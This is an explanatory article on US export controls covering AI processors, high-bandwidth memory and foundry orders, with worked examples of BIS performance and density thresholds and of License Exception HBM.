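# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory and on foundry production of AI chips

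## What did US chip controls cover before memory and foundries were added?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in items with both civilian and military uses. For the first two years, the chip rules mainly covered finished processors, supercomputers and the machinery for making advanced chips. BIS added high-bandwidth memory, a component of most large AI processors, in December 2024. In January 2025, it imposed new requirements on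 foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

The official reason for the controls is military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to improve the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to track its own citizens. The US had restricted chip sales to China before then, but mostly company by company. The best-known target was the telecoms firm Huawei. The 2022 rule set a performance threshold and applied it to the whole country. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes commercial technology available to the armed forces, had made it hard for sellers to tell civilian orders from military ones.

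### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip is usually several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies next to it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply it with data much faster than ordinary memory could. The package holds the pieces together, wires them to each other over very short distances and connects them to a circuit board.

Different companies do these jobs. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the circuit and sells the finished product, but has no chip factory. A foundry makes the logic die to the designer's plans, and the largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The leading makers of HBM are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory makers can work closely with designers, and Nvidia has announced a multiyear technology partnership with SK hynix on the next generations of memory. Either the foundry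 or an outside contractor does the packaging. Such a contractor is called an OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". Four companies can therefore work on one processor, and the designer may be the only one that knows what the finished product can do.

### How a US export control works

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code. The code for advanced AI processors is 3A090. Whether the sale of a listed item needs a license depends on both its code and its destination. BIS sorts destinations into country groups for this purpose. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

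When a sale needs a license, officials judge the application under a review policy published by BIS. Under a presumption of approval, applicants can expect approval unless there is a problem with the deal. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, applicants should expect a denial, but officials can still consider and approve individual cases, as BIS clarified in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). License exceptions are standing permissions for sales that meet set conditions.

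Some controls apply to particular buyers rather than particular products. The Entity List names foreign organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation an item subject to the EAR needs a license, often even if the item could otherwise be exported without one. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

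Much of the world's chip manufacturing takes place in Asia, so these controls would have little effect if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad. It applies when an item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. The plant also qualifies if only a major component, such as an essential machine, was built with US technology. Each version of the rule adds conditions on the product and on its destination or the parties involved. In 2020, BIS used the rule to claim authority over chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment.

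Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a processor above the US performance limit and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. Although no American firm takes part and nothing crosses a US border, TSMC needs a US license to ship the chip to Shanghai, because its plant runs partly on American equipment and the chip therefore falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The same applies to a South Korean factory that uses American machines, if its product is on the control list. This form of control depends on US tools having no good substitutes. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security judged it "extremely challenging" to make chips above the limits without them.

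### The October 2022 rule

BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and created entry 3A090 for it. The entry covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included connection speed because developers train large AI models on many processors that have to keep passing results to each other. Traffic between a chip and its working memory did not count toward the 600-gigabyte threshold. Most applications to sell the covered chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

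The computing score later got the name total processing performance (TPP), and the 2023 rule tidied up its definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in AI models. The formula includes a 2 because industry data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

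Nvidia lists a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the A100, its data-centre processor from 2020. That is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the A100's TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, a little over the limit. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. When a chip's scores differ between number lengths, the highest one counts. Sellers must use the chip's speed on full ("dense") calculations, not the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

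The same rule also put some chipmaking machines on the control list and required licenses for items going to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. It restricted the help that Americans could give such plants and created a separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers. Two new foreign direct product rules covered advanced computing items and supercomputers. A third, for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, let BIS control more of the foreign-made goods going to them. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

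BIS put the rule into force before hearing from the public, partly to avoid giving buyers time to stockpile, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Companies complained about the lack of warning and the density of the text. One commenter said only a small group of specialists could follow it. BIS disagreed but rewrote the formula.

### Why BIS changed the limits in 2023

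The weakness of the 2022 control was that it covered only chips that met two conditions, so a designer could avoid it by missing just one. Nvidia soon released the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company cut the speed of the link between processors to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. The Chinese firm DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips outside the 2022 control offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

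The rule of October 2023 therefore dropped the connection-speed condition from 3A090. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough, which caught the A800. That would have left an obvious way round, since a buyer could take a larger number of smaller chips and end up with the same total. BIS met it with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. (Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the kind in modern advanced chips, goes into the area.) It also split the entry in two, with 3A090.a for the most powerful processors and 3A090.b for weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use for large-scale training. A chip falls under an entry if it fits any one of that entry's rows:

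| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A100 shows how a density threshold catches chips that a cap on TPP alone would miss. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. A chip with half the TPP and half the area would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so 3A090.a would still cover it. To avoid 3A090.a, a designer has to spread the computing power over more silicon, which costs money, or go below a TPP of 1,600, which means that a data centre needs many more chips for the same work.

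BIS tried to avoid restricting ordinary consumer products. The entry does not apply to a chip with a TPP under 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. BIS also created a license exception for consumer chips above that figure and for data-centre chips in 3A090.b, under which a seller to China notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer.

BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries, after seeing reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The requirement now covered countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which raise concerns about national security or missile technology, and the rest of D:5, with an exemption for close partners. BIS would presume approval of applications for countries outside D:5, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau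 or a D:5 country, in which case it would presume denial. Such a buyer now needed a license anywhere in the world, so a Chinese cloud company could not avoid the rule by opening a data centre in Europe.

In November 2023, Nvidia announced another redesigned chip, the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer computing cores but no cut in memory. By the specifications that analysts reported at the time, it had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. Both were just below the levels that would have put it in 3A090.b, which were a TPP of 2,400 or a performance density of 3.2.

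### Memory and foundry orders

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule set a limit based on memory. The 2022 rule deliberately left memory traffic out of its measure of connection speed, and the 2023 tests measured only arithmetic performance and the area of the logic die. HBM inside a controlled processor needed a license because the processor did, but an HBM stack sold on its own did not meet the 3A090 tests. A Chinese designer that could get a logic die was therefore free to order the memory separately from South Korea, unless the Entity List or the supercomputer rule applied. This is a little odd, because BIS already used the presence of HBM as a warning sign of an AI processor in its 2023 guidance to foundries.

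BIS issued that guidance because the license requirement depends on a chip's performance, which a foundry does not necessarily know. The foundry has an order, a design and the customer's word. BIS therefore added "Red Flag 19", a red flag being a circumstance that obliges a seller to make enquiries before going ahead. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry should assume that a product probably needed a license, until it had established otherwise, if the product was to contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors and the order came from a Chinese company or one of the listed destinations.

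The 50-billion-transistor threshold did not match the density test well. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors and would have raised the flag. The imaginary half-size A100 would have about 27 billion and would not have raised it, even though it is also a 3A090.a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits, and that the flag did not help foundries with those chips.

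A dishonest customer could also order a die just under the transistor count and have a packaging company build it into a product over the performance limit, which the foundry would never see. Even if the foundry did its own packaging and testing, its contract might bar it from analysing the customer's design file, and a design file is a poor guide to how fast the finished chip will run. BIS said it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In 2024 it emerged that dies TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

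## Why did high-bandwidth memory become a target?

Whoever turned the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo into AI processors also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put beside them. HBM largely determines how fast a chip can run a large language model, and only three companies make it at a competitive scale.

### How a stack is built

An ordinary computer's working memory is dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. It sits on separate chips, and its data reach the processor through a fairly narrow set of wires on the circuit board. HBM also uses DRAM, but stacks the dies vertically. The manufacturer grinds the dies thin, makes tiny holes through them and fills the holes with metal to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, that connect one die to the next. Between four and sixteen dies go on top of a base die, whose logic circuits manage traffic between the stack and the processor.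 A packaging plant then mounts the stack right next to the processor on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. AMD began the work that led to this design in the mid-2000s, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013.

The short distance makes room for many more connections. A stack has 1,024 data connections in the generations up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4. Its bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second, is the number of connections times the speed of each one. An HBM3 connection carries up to 6.4 gigabits per second, so a stack can deliver 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s). (Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes.) A module of DDR5, the standard server memory, delivers about 51 GB/s. The maximum figures for each generation come from two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026),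 in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*:

| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 |

Actual products differ from these figures. The HBM3E stacks listed by Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, hold 24 GB with eight dies or 36 GB with twelve. HBM4 can run faster than the 2,048 GB/s in the table, which comes from the standard that the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025 and is based on a maximum of 8 gigabits per second per connection. Siemens gives a range of up to 12.8 gigabits per second, which would give about 3,300 GB/s per stack.

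### Why bandwidth limits AI work

A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a phase called decode. According to *TileLens* (2026), the chip must read all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every new token. It must also read the user's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. The chip does very little arithmetic with each number before it needs the next one. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, decode requires roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

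Suppose a model has 70 GB of weights, ignoring the cache for now. A chip with 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, about what five stacks of HBM3 provide, can read the weights 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 times a second, so one user can get at most 57 tokens per second. With 1.2 TB/s, about what four stacks of HBM2 provide, the maximum is 17 tokens per second.

Faster arithmetic would not raise either number. If the model has 70 billion one-byte weights, each token takes 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second has enough arithmetic capacity for about 7,100 tokens per second. With a single user and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, its arithmetic units would be busy less than 1 percent of the time.

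Cloud companies avoid this waste by serving many users in a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone. In the example, the arithmetic units reach their limit at about 125 users with the faster memory and about 420 with the slower. Beyond that point, extra bandwidth makes no difference because computing power is the constraint. Computing power is often the limit in prefill too, and Ma and Patterson note that training resembles prefill, because the chip works on many tokens at once. Training still takes a lot of memory, but the bandwidth argument is clearly stronger for running models than for training them.

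Batching helps less with long contexts, because users can share the model's weights but each needs a separate cache. The cache of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, takes up 1 GB per user at a context of 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). If users of the 70 GB model had caches of that size, the chip would have to read at least 1 GB per token, however large the batch was. The chip with 4 TB/s could therefore produce at most 4,000 tokens per second, although its arithmetic units could handle 7,100. With 1.2 TB/s, it could produce at most 1,200. Memory capacity would also limit the batch size. Five HBM3 stacks hold at most 120 GB, which leaves room for 50 caches next to the weights. With a batch of 50 users, the chip has to read all 120 GB to generate one token for each user, so at 4 TB/s it produces about 1,700 tokens per second.

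Reasoning models increase the load on memory because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Each query requires more decoding, and the cache grows as the chain gets longer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that memory now matters more than arithmetic for the speed of language models.

This helps explain the appeal of Nvidia's H20, which had much less computing power than the H100 but no less memory. ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* links Chinese demand for the H20 to the wave of Chinese reasoning models that began with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. The US performance tests did not cover memory, the feature that made the H20 good at running these models.

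Processors have long been gaining speed faster than memory. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this growing gap the "memory wall" in 1994. Ma and Patterson calculate that the speed of Nvidia's processors on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI models use shorter numbers, so this comparison fits scientific computing better. According to the newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026), Micron showed a slide at an industry conference in August 2026 with computing power tripling every two years and HBM bandwidth only doubling.

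### Three suppliers and few Chinese alternatives

HBM is a better target for export controls than a component with many suppliers, because few companies make it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK hynix had 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). No Chinese company appears in the HBM ranking, although China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had 10 percent of the overall DRAM market. All three HBM suppliers are based in the United States or an allied country, and production depends on a handful of plants in East Asia (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, *High Bandwidth Memory*, 2026).

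HBM is also a separate product until a packaging plant joins it to a processor, so a government can stop a shipment of memory even when it has no control over the logic die. The memory is expensive, too, and made up about half the cost of Nvidia's H100, according to Wang's December 2024 analysis, *Export Controls and HBM*.

New suppliers are slow to appear because several parts of high-bandwidth memory are difficult to make. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) lists the DRAM dies, the base die and the packaging. The news site Tom's Hardware expects assembly to hold back Chinese producers even if their DRAM is good enough. Dies can warp, bonds can fail, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. If each die had a 99 percent chance of being added without a fault, about 89 percent of twelve-die stacks and 85 percent of sixteen-die stacks would work.

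Even experienced companies have trouble making high-bandwidth memory. SK hynix, the market leader, had to delay mass production of HBM4 to the third quarter of 2026 because of signal-timing problems at the interface, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Samsung began making HBM2 in 2016, but at the end of 2024 it was still struggling to meet Nvidia's standard for the most advanced stacks.

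HBM does not, however, require the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM Maker Developing HBM-Like Memory*. The leading companies are thought to have used well-established processes for HBM2E and HBM3, so China's lack of the newest lithography machines is less of an obstacle for HBM than for logic chips. Chinese companies mainly lacked experience with stacking, and Wang attributes much of that to underinvestment. Few companies saw a large market for HBM before the AI boom, and Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019. A shortage of experience can hold a country back for years, but companies with enough money and equipment can overcome it.

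In late 2024 China still lagged in HBM production. Wang reported that CXMT had only recently started mass production of HBM2, six to eight years after the leaders. Huawei's latest Ascend AI processors used HBM2 and HBM2E from Samsung and SK hynix. Two other Chinese designers also used HBM, with four HBM2E stacks in Biren's BR100 processor and two HBM2 stacks in one of Enflame's chips. According to ChinaTalk, these stacks probably came from the same two companies. In early 2026 Huawei was still relying mainly on Samsung stacks that it had stockpiled, according to AI Frontiers.

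### The reasons BIS gave

BIS made a similar argument when it imposed the control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It wrote that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain HBM, and that memory has to improve at a similar rate to logic chips for processors to reach their full performance. BIS called HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale" (inference is the use of a trained model). The worked example above supports this claim more strongly for inference than for training. For training, the better argument is that designers put HBM in nearly every large AI processor, so a country that cannot get HBM has trouble building such processors.

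BIS also said it wanted to slow China's attempts to make its own advanced AI chips. China's AI chips relied on imported HBM. This explains why the new control covers only stacks sold on their own, with a threshold low enough to catch every HBM stack then in production. HBM already inside a processor fell under the rules for that processor, so BIS saw no need for a second control. As a result, Chinese designers could not buy HBM for their own chips, but foreign processors below the performance limits could still be exported to China with the same memory inside.

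The security concerns were similar to those of 2022. BIS also argued that advanced AI could support cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

### What a designer could use instead

The most obvious substitute is ordinary memory, which is cheap and plentiful but slow. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, an HBM4 stack at a modest speed setting delivers 1,638 GB/s and uses 40 watts. Matching that bandwidth would take about 32 DDR5 modules, which would use about 385 watts, and a processor has limited room along its edges for the wiring. LPDDR5, the low-power memory used in phones, would use only about 96 watts but would also take 32 modules. A more realistic design, with eight DDR5 modules, would have about 410 GB/s. It could run the 70 GB model at no more than six tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 in the HBM3 example.

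The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* describes two Chinese supercomputers from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, that appear to use 14-nanometre processors and older DDR4 memory instead of HBM. They suggest that supercomputers can be built without HBM, but they provide little evidence about the cost of serving a language model to millions of people. Ordinary memory may be more useful as a supplement to HBM. *BOOST* proposes letting the processor read from the server's main memory and from HBM at the same time, which adds some bandwidth, but HBM would still supply most of the total.

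A company can also divide the weights among several processors, so that each one reads only its own share and the bandwidths add up. Three processors with 1.2 TB/s each could in theory give one user 51 tokens per second, close to the 57 from a single chip with 4 TB/s. The company would need at least three anyway, because four HBM2 stacks hold only 32 GB. It would also need three logic dies instead of one, more electricity and a fast network. The processors must constantly exchange small messages, and Ma and Patterson point out that in decode the delay on each message matters more than the capacity of the link.

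*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the 2022 rule underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It calls the method radically inefficient but effective. The method is also a weak way around a memory control because it still requires HBM. The three processors in the example need twelve stacks of HBM2, while the single processor needs five of HBM3, so the designer can use older memory but has to obtain more of it.

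A designer can avoid external memory by putting the memory on the processor die. This on-chip memory, called SRAM, is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The American companies Cerebras and Groq built AI processors this way, and Cerebras made chips the size of a whole wafer. Language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM. The approach looks especially unattractive for China because it uses more of the advanced logic silicon that other US controls already restrict.

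High-bandwidth flash, a newer idea, would stack flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson expect a stack to hold 512 GB and to be read about as fast as an HBM4 stack. But *SlipStream* (2026) estimates that writing would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than with HBM, and that the stacks could use up to four times as much power for the same bandwidth. Flash also wears out after many writes. It could hold the weights, which do not change while a model is in use, but not the caches, which change with every token. A system would therefore still need some HBM, though less of it, and the maker of the flash stacks would still have to master stacking.

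Software is the cheapest way to reduce the need for HBM. Storing each weight in four bits rather than eight halves the data to read, usually with some loss of accuracy. In the example, this would raise the slower chip from 17 tokens per second to 34. Other programs compress the caches or manage their space more efficiently. Designers can also divide a model into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, as DeepSeek does, though all the experts must still be stored. DeepSeek R1's weights take up 670 GB, which would fill 28 HBM3 stacks of the largest size. Because prefill needs less bandwidth than decode, a company short of HBM can run the two phases on different machines and reserve its best memory for decode.

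Most of these methods also work on chips with better memory. Four-bit weights bring the slower chip to 34 tokens per second and the faster one to 114, so the ratio between them stays the same. Changing the models themselves could do more to reduce the dependence on memory. Diffusion models for text produce many tokens at once and then refine them over several rounds, and Ma and Patterson expect them to increase demand for computing power but not for memory bandwidth. If they replaced models that write token by token, HBM would become somewhat less important.

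## What does the rule on high-bandwidth memory forbid?

Since December 2024, companies have needed a US license to ship stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and the US will probably refuse one if the buyer is Chinese. The requirement covers stacks from South Korea as well as the United States. The rule also restricts the machines, software and expert help that Chinese companies can get for advanced memory plants, in order to keep them from making their own HBM.

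The memory control was one part of a large package. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists eight major actions, the first on HBM and the second on chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists new controls on 24 types of tools, two new foreign direct product rules for equipment and eight new red flags. A companion rule added organisations involved in making advanced chips or chipmaking tools to the Entity List. BIS released the package on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until December 31 to comply with the memory control. A shipment already on its way on January 6, 2025 could go ahead if the exporter completed it by February 3.

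### The density threshold

The new entry on the control list, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²). The formula is simple:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in mm².

If a stack comes in its own package, the seller uses the bandwidth and the area of the package.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it chose a density test because a plain limit on bandwidth would have been easier to avoid. If BIS had banned stacks above 500 GB/s, for example, a memory maker could have replaced one HBM3 stack of 819 GB/s with two legal stacks of half the size and about 410 GB/s each. A processor with twice as many of these stacks would have had the same total bandwidth. Under the density test, the small stacks are treated the same as the large one because they have the same bandwidth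 density. BIS also noted that using more, smaller chips would add little cost.

Bandwidth figures are easy to find, but the area of a stack is harder to pin down. The Next Platform estimated 100 to 125 square millimetres. The table applies that range to three generations, and adds the area at which each stack would drop to 2 GB/s/mm²:

| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 125 mm² | Density at 100 mm² | Area at which density falls to 2 |
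|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 154 mm² |
| HBM2E | 461 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 231 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 410 mm² |

All three are over the threshold, which fits BIS's statement that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. An error in the estimated area would hardly matter for the newer generations. An HBM3 stack would have to cover 410 square millimetres, about half the area of the A100's logic die, to get down to 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. A DDR5 server module, which provides 51 GB/s, would have to fit into a square about 5 millimetres on each side to reach it.

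The entry covers any DRAM above the threshold, including custom designs that do not follow the industry's HBM standards. The text is less clear about how to score a stack that its maker deliberately sells at a reduced speed. For processors, BIS tells sellers to use the theoretical maximum and the highest figure that the manufacturer advertises, but the note on memory has no such instruction.

### Who needs a license

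A seller needs a license to send a 3A090.c stack to Macau or to a country in group D:5, which includes China. The requirement also covers transfers within those places, so a company in Shanghai needs a license to sell its stacks to one in Shenzhen. A seller also needs a license to deliver a stack anywhere else if it knows, or has reason to know, that the stack is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. This covers a Chinese designer's subsidiary in Singapore but not a locally owned company there.

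The rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers fewer countries than the rule for processors, which also covers countries in groups D:1 and D:4. A company in one of those countries that has no Chinese parent can buy HBM without a license if no other restriction applies.

BIS presumes approval of license applications for buyers in China whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside Macau and the D:5 countries, such as an American company with a packaging plant in China. It presumes denial of all other applications. The license exceptions that BIS created in 2023 for consumer processors and weaker data-centre chips do not apply to loose HBM stacks, because BIS worried that buyers would divert the stacks into AI processors.

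The license requirement also covers software and technology for developing or producing HBM. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* notes that it does not cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States. An American memory maker therefore needs no license under this provision to let a Chinese engineer on its US staff work with HBM technology.

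BIS estimated that the HBM control, the new red flags and the new foreign direct product rules would together add only about 75 license applications a year.

The rules are intricate enough that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made mistakes in its own text. When it reprinted entry 3A090 in January 2025, the license table applied a worldwide requirement to the "entire entry, except 3A090.a", although BIS had meant that requirement for 3A090.a itself. Read literally, the table required a license to ship HBM to any country. BIS corrected the requirement in February.

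### Stacks from South Korea

South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM. BIS controls this foreign-made memory through its existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items, which now also covers 3A090.c stacks.

If a designer in Shanghai orders HBM3 from SK hynix in South Korea, whether the rule applies depends first on whether SK hynix's plant relies on US technology, which memory makers can hardly avoid. BIS wrote, when explaining the equipment controls in the same package, that American tools are so common in chip factories that one can presume every integrated circuit was made using at least one of them.

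The stack has a bandwidth density of roughly 6.6 to 8.2 GB/s/mm², which places it under 3A090.c. It is also going to China, so SK hynix needs a US license, and the application faces a presumption of denial.

The memory control has no list of exempt countries, so SK hynix would still be subject to the US requirement even if South Korea passed a law against the same exports. By contrast, BIS largely exempted exports of foreign-made chipmaking machines from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments can control such machines themselves. South Korea is not on that list.

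### License Exception HBM

Some older stacks can still go to Chinese designers without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* permits exports of 3A090.c items that meet all of its conditions. The exporter works through them roughly as follows:

1. The stack must have a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s/mm².
2. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea. Its ultimate parent cannot be in Macau or a D:5 country.
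3. For a shipment to Macau or a D:5 country, the company that designs the finished product must buy the memory directly. Other rules must not bar it from receiving the memory, which rules out Huawei because it is on the Entity List.
4. The exporter must ship the memory straight to the packaging site. It cannot sell to distributors or ship through intermediaries, except for freight forwarders and customs agents that the packaging site hires.
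5. The site cannot be a facility in Macau or a D:5 country that also produces advanced chips.
6. The finished product must stay below the performance limits for processors in entry 3A090. (There is a narrow exception for work under a temporary general license.)

The remaining duties depend on who owns the packaging site. If the site is headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country (A:6 includes Taiwan) and has no Chinese parent, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. For any other site, including a Chinese-owned one, the finished products must go back to the exporter. The exporter counts the stacks inside them, compares the number with what it shipped, and only then sends the products to the designer. BIS can ask to see either kind of confirmation.

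An order of 10,000 stacks is enough for 2,500 processors with four stacks each. If a Chinese packaging company returns only 2,470 finished processors, 120 stacks, or 1.2 percent, are missing. A discrepancy above 1 percent is a red flag. The exporter must stop the delivery and cannot send more HBM to that designer or packaging site until it has an explanation. If it cannot resolve the problem, it must report the quantities, the companies, the end use and the steps it has taken to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

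The count is a sensible check, but the 1 percent threshold is awkward. The exporter counts only stacks inside finished products, so the count doesn't distinguish a stack that the packaging company ruined and threw away from one it stole. Packaging HBM is difficult, and an honest company could easily lose more than 1 percent. A dishonest one could keep up to 100 stacks from each order of 10,000 without raising a red flag, because the exporter is supposed to confirm that the numbers match but has to report a gap only above 1 percent. BIS requires no equivalent count when the site belongs to an American or allied company, and relies instead on the site's written assurance.

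The exception is of limited use even to a designer that follows the rules. The designer can buy memory for a processor about as powerful as Nvidia's H20, which was just below the computing limits. But a chip with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, roughly what five HBM3 stacks provide, would need 13 HBM2 stacks, which would be very hard to fit around one processor.

### The difference between 2 and 3.3

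HBM2 has a density of about 3.1, which is above the control's threshold of 2, so exporting it to China requires a license unless the exporter can meet every condition of the exception, including a density below 3.3. Some press accounts mistook the exception's limit of 3.3 for the control's threshold. The Next Platform wrote that HBM exported to China had to have a density below 3.3, and concluded that HBM2 would "make the cut". *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a notice for companies filing US export declarations, correctly describes the exception as covering "certain less advanced HBM units".

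The two numbers create three groups:

| Memory bandwidth density | Treatment when the buyer is Chinese |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Outside 3A090.c |
| More than 2 but less than 3.3 | License required, unless License Exception HBM applies |
| 3.3 or more | License required, with no access to License Exception HBM |

Whether HBM2 can use the exception depends on the exact area of the stack. At 307 GB/s, its bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre only if the stack is larger than 93 square millimetres. An HBM2E stack at full speed would have to be larger than 140 square millimetres, well above The Next Platform's estimate, so HBM2E almost certainly does not qualify. This matters because several Chinese AI processors used HBM2E when the rule came out.

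BIS also added HBM to a temporary general license for foreign companies with supply chains in China. Companies in China with headquarters elsewhere can assemble, test and distribute products that contain HBM if the final user is outside the restricted countries and not Chinese-owned. HBM can also go into products for any destination if those products are not controlled AI items. BIS explained that some consumer electronics contain HBM but are of no concern for advanced AI. This permission expires on December 31, 2026 under the December 2024 text.

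The wording is flawed here too. The general license lists 3A090.c among the items it covers, but by its terms it lifts only the license requirement in the paragraph on processors, and the requirement for HBM is in a different paragraph. BIS evidently meant to include the memory, since it wrote special conditions for it, but a cautious lawyer would want BIS to confirm this in writing.

### Memory inside a processor package

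Entry 3A090.c usually no longer covers HBM once it is in the same package as a processor. The entry excludes packages that contain both HBM and a logic chip if their "dominant function" is processing. It covers HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as a control interface. Without that clarification, a seller could have argued that every HBM stack was a combined product because it has a base die at the bottom.

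The classification works like this:

| Product | Entry | Test |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stack with its base die | 3A090.c | Memory bandwidth density |
| Processor with HBM, above the computing limits | 3A090.a or 3A090.b | Total processing performance and performance density |
| Processor with HBM, below the computing limits | None of the three | No limit on memory |

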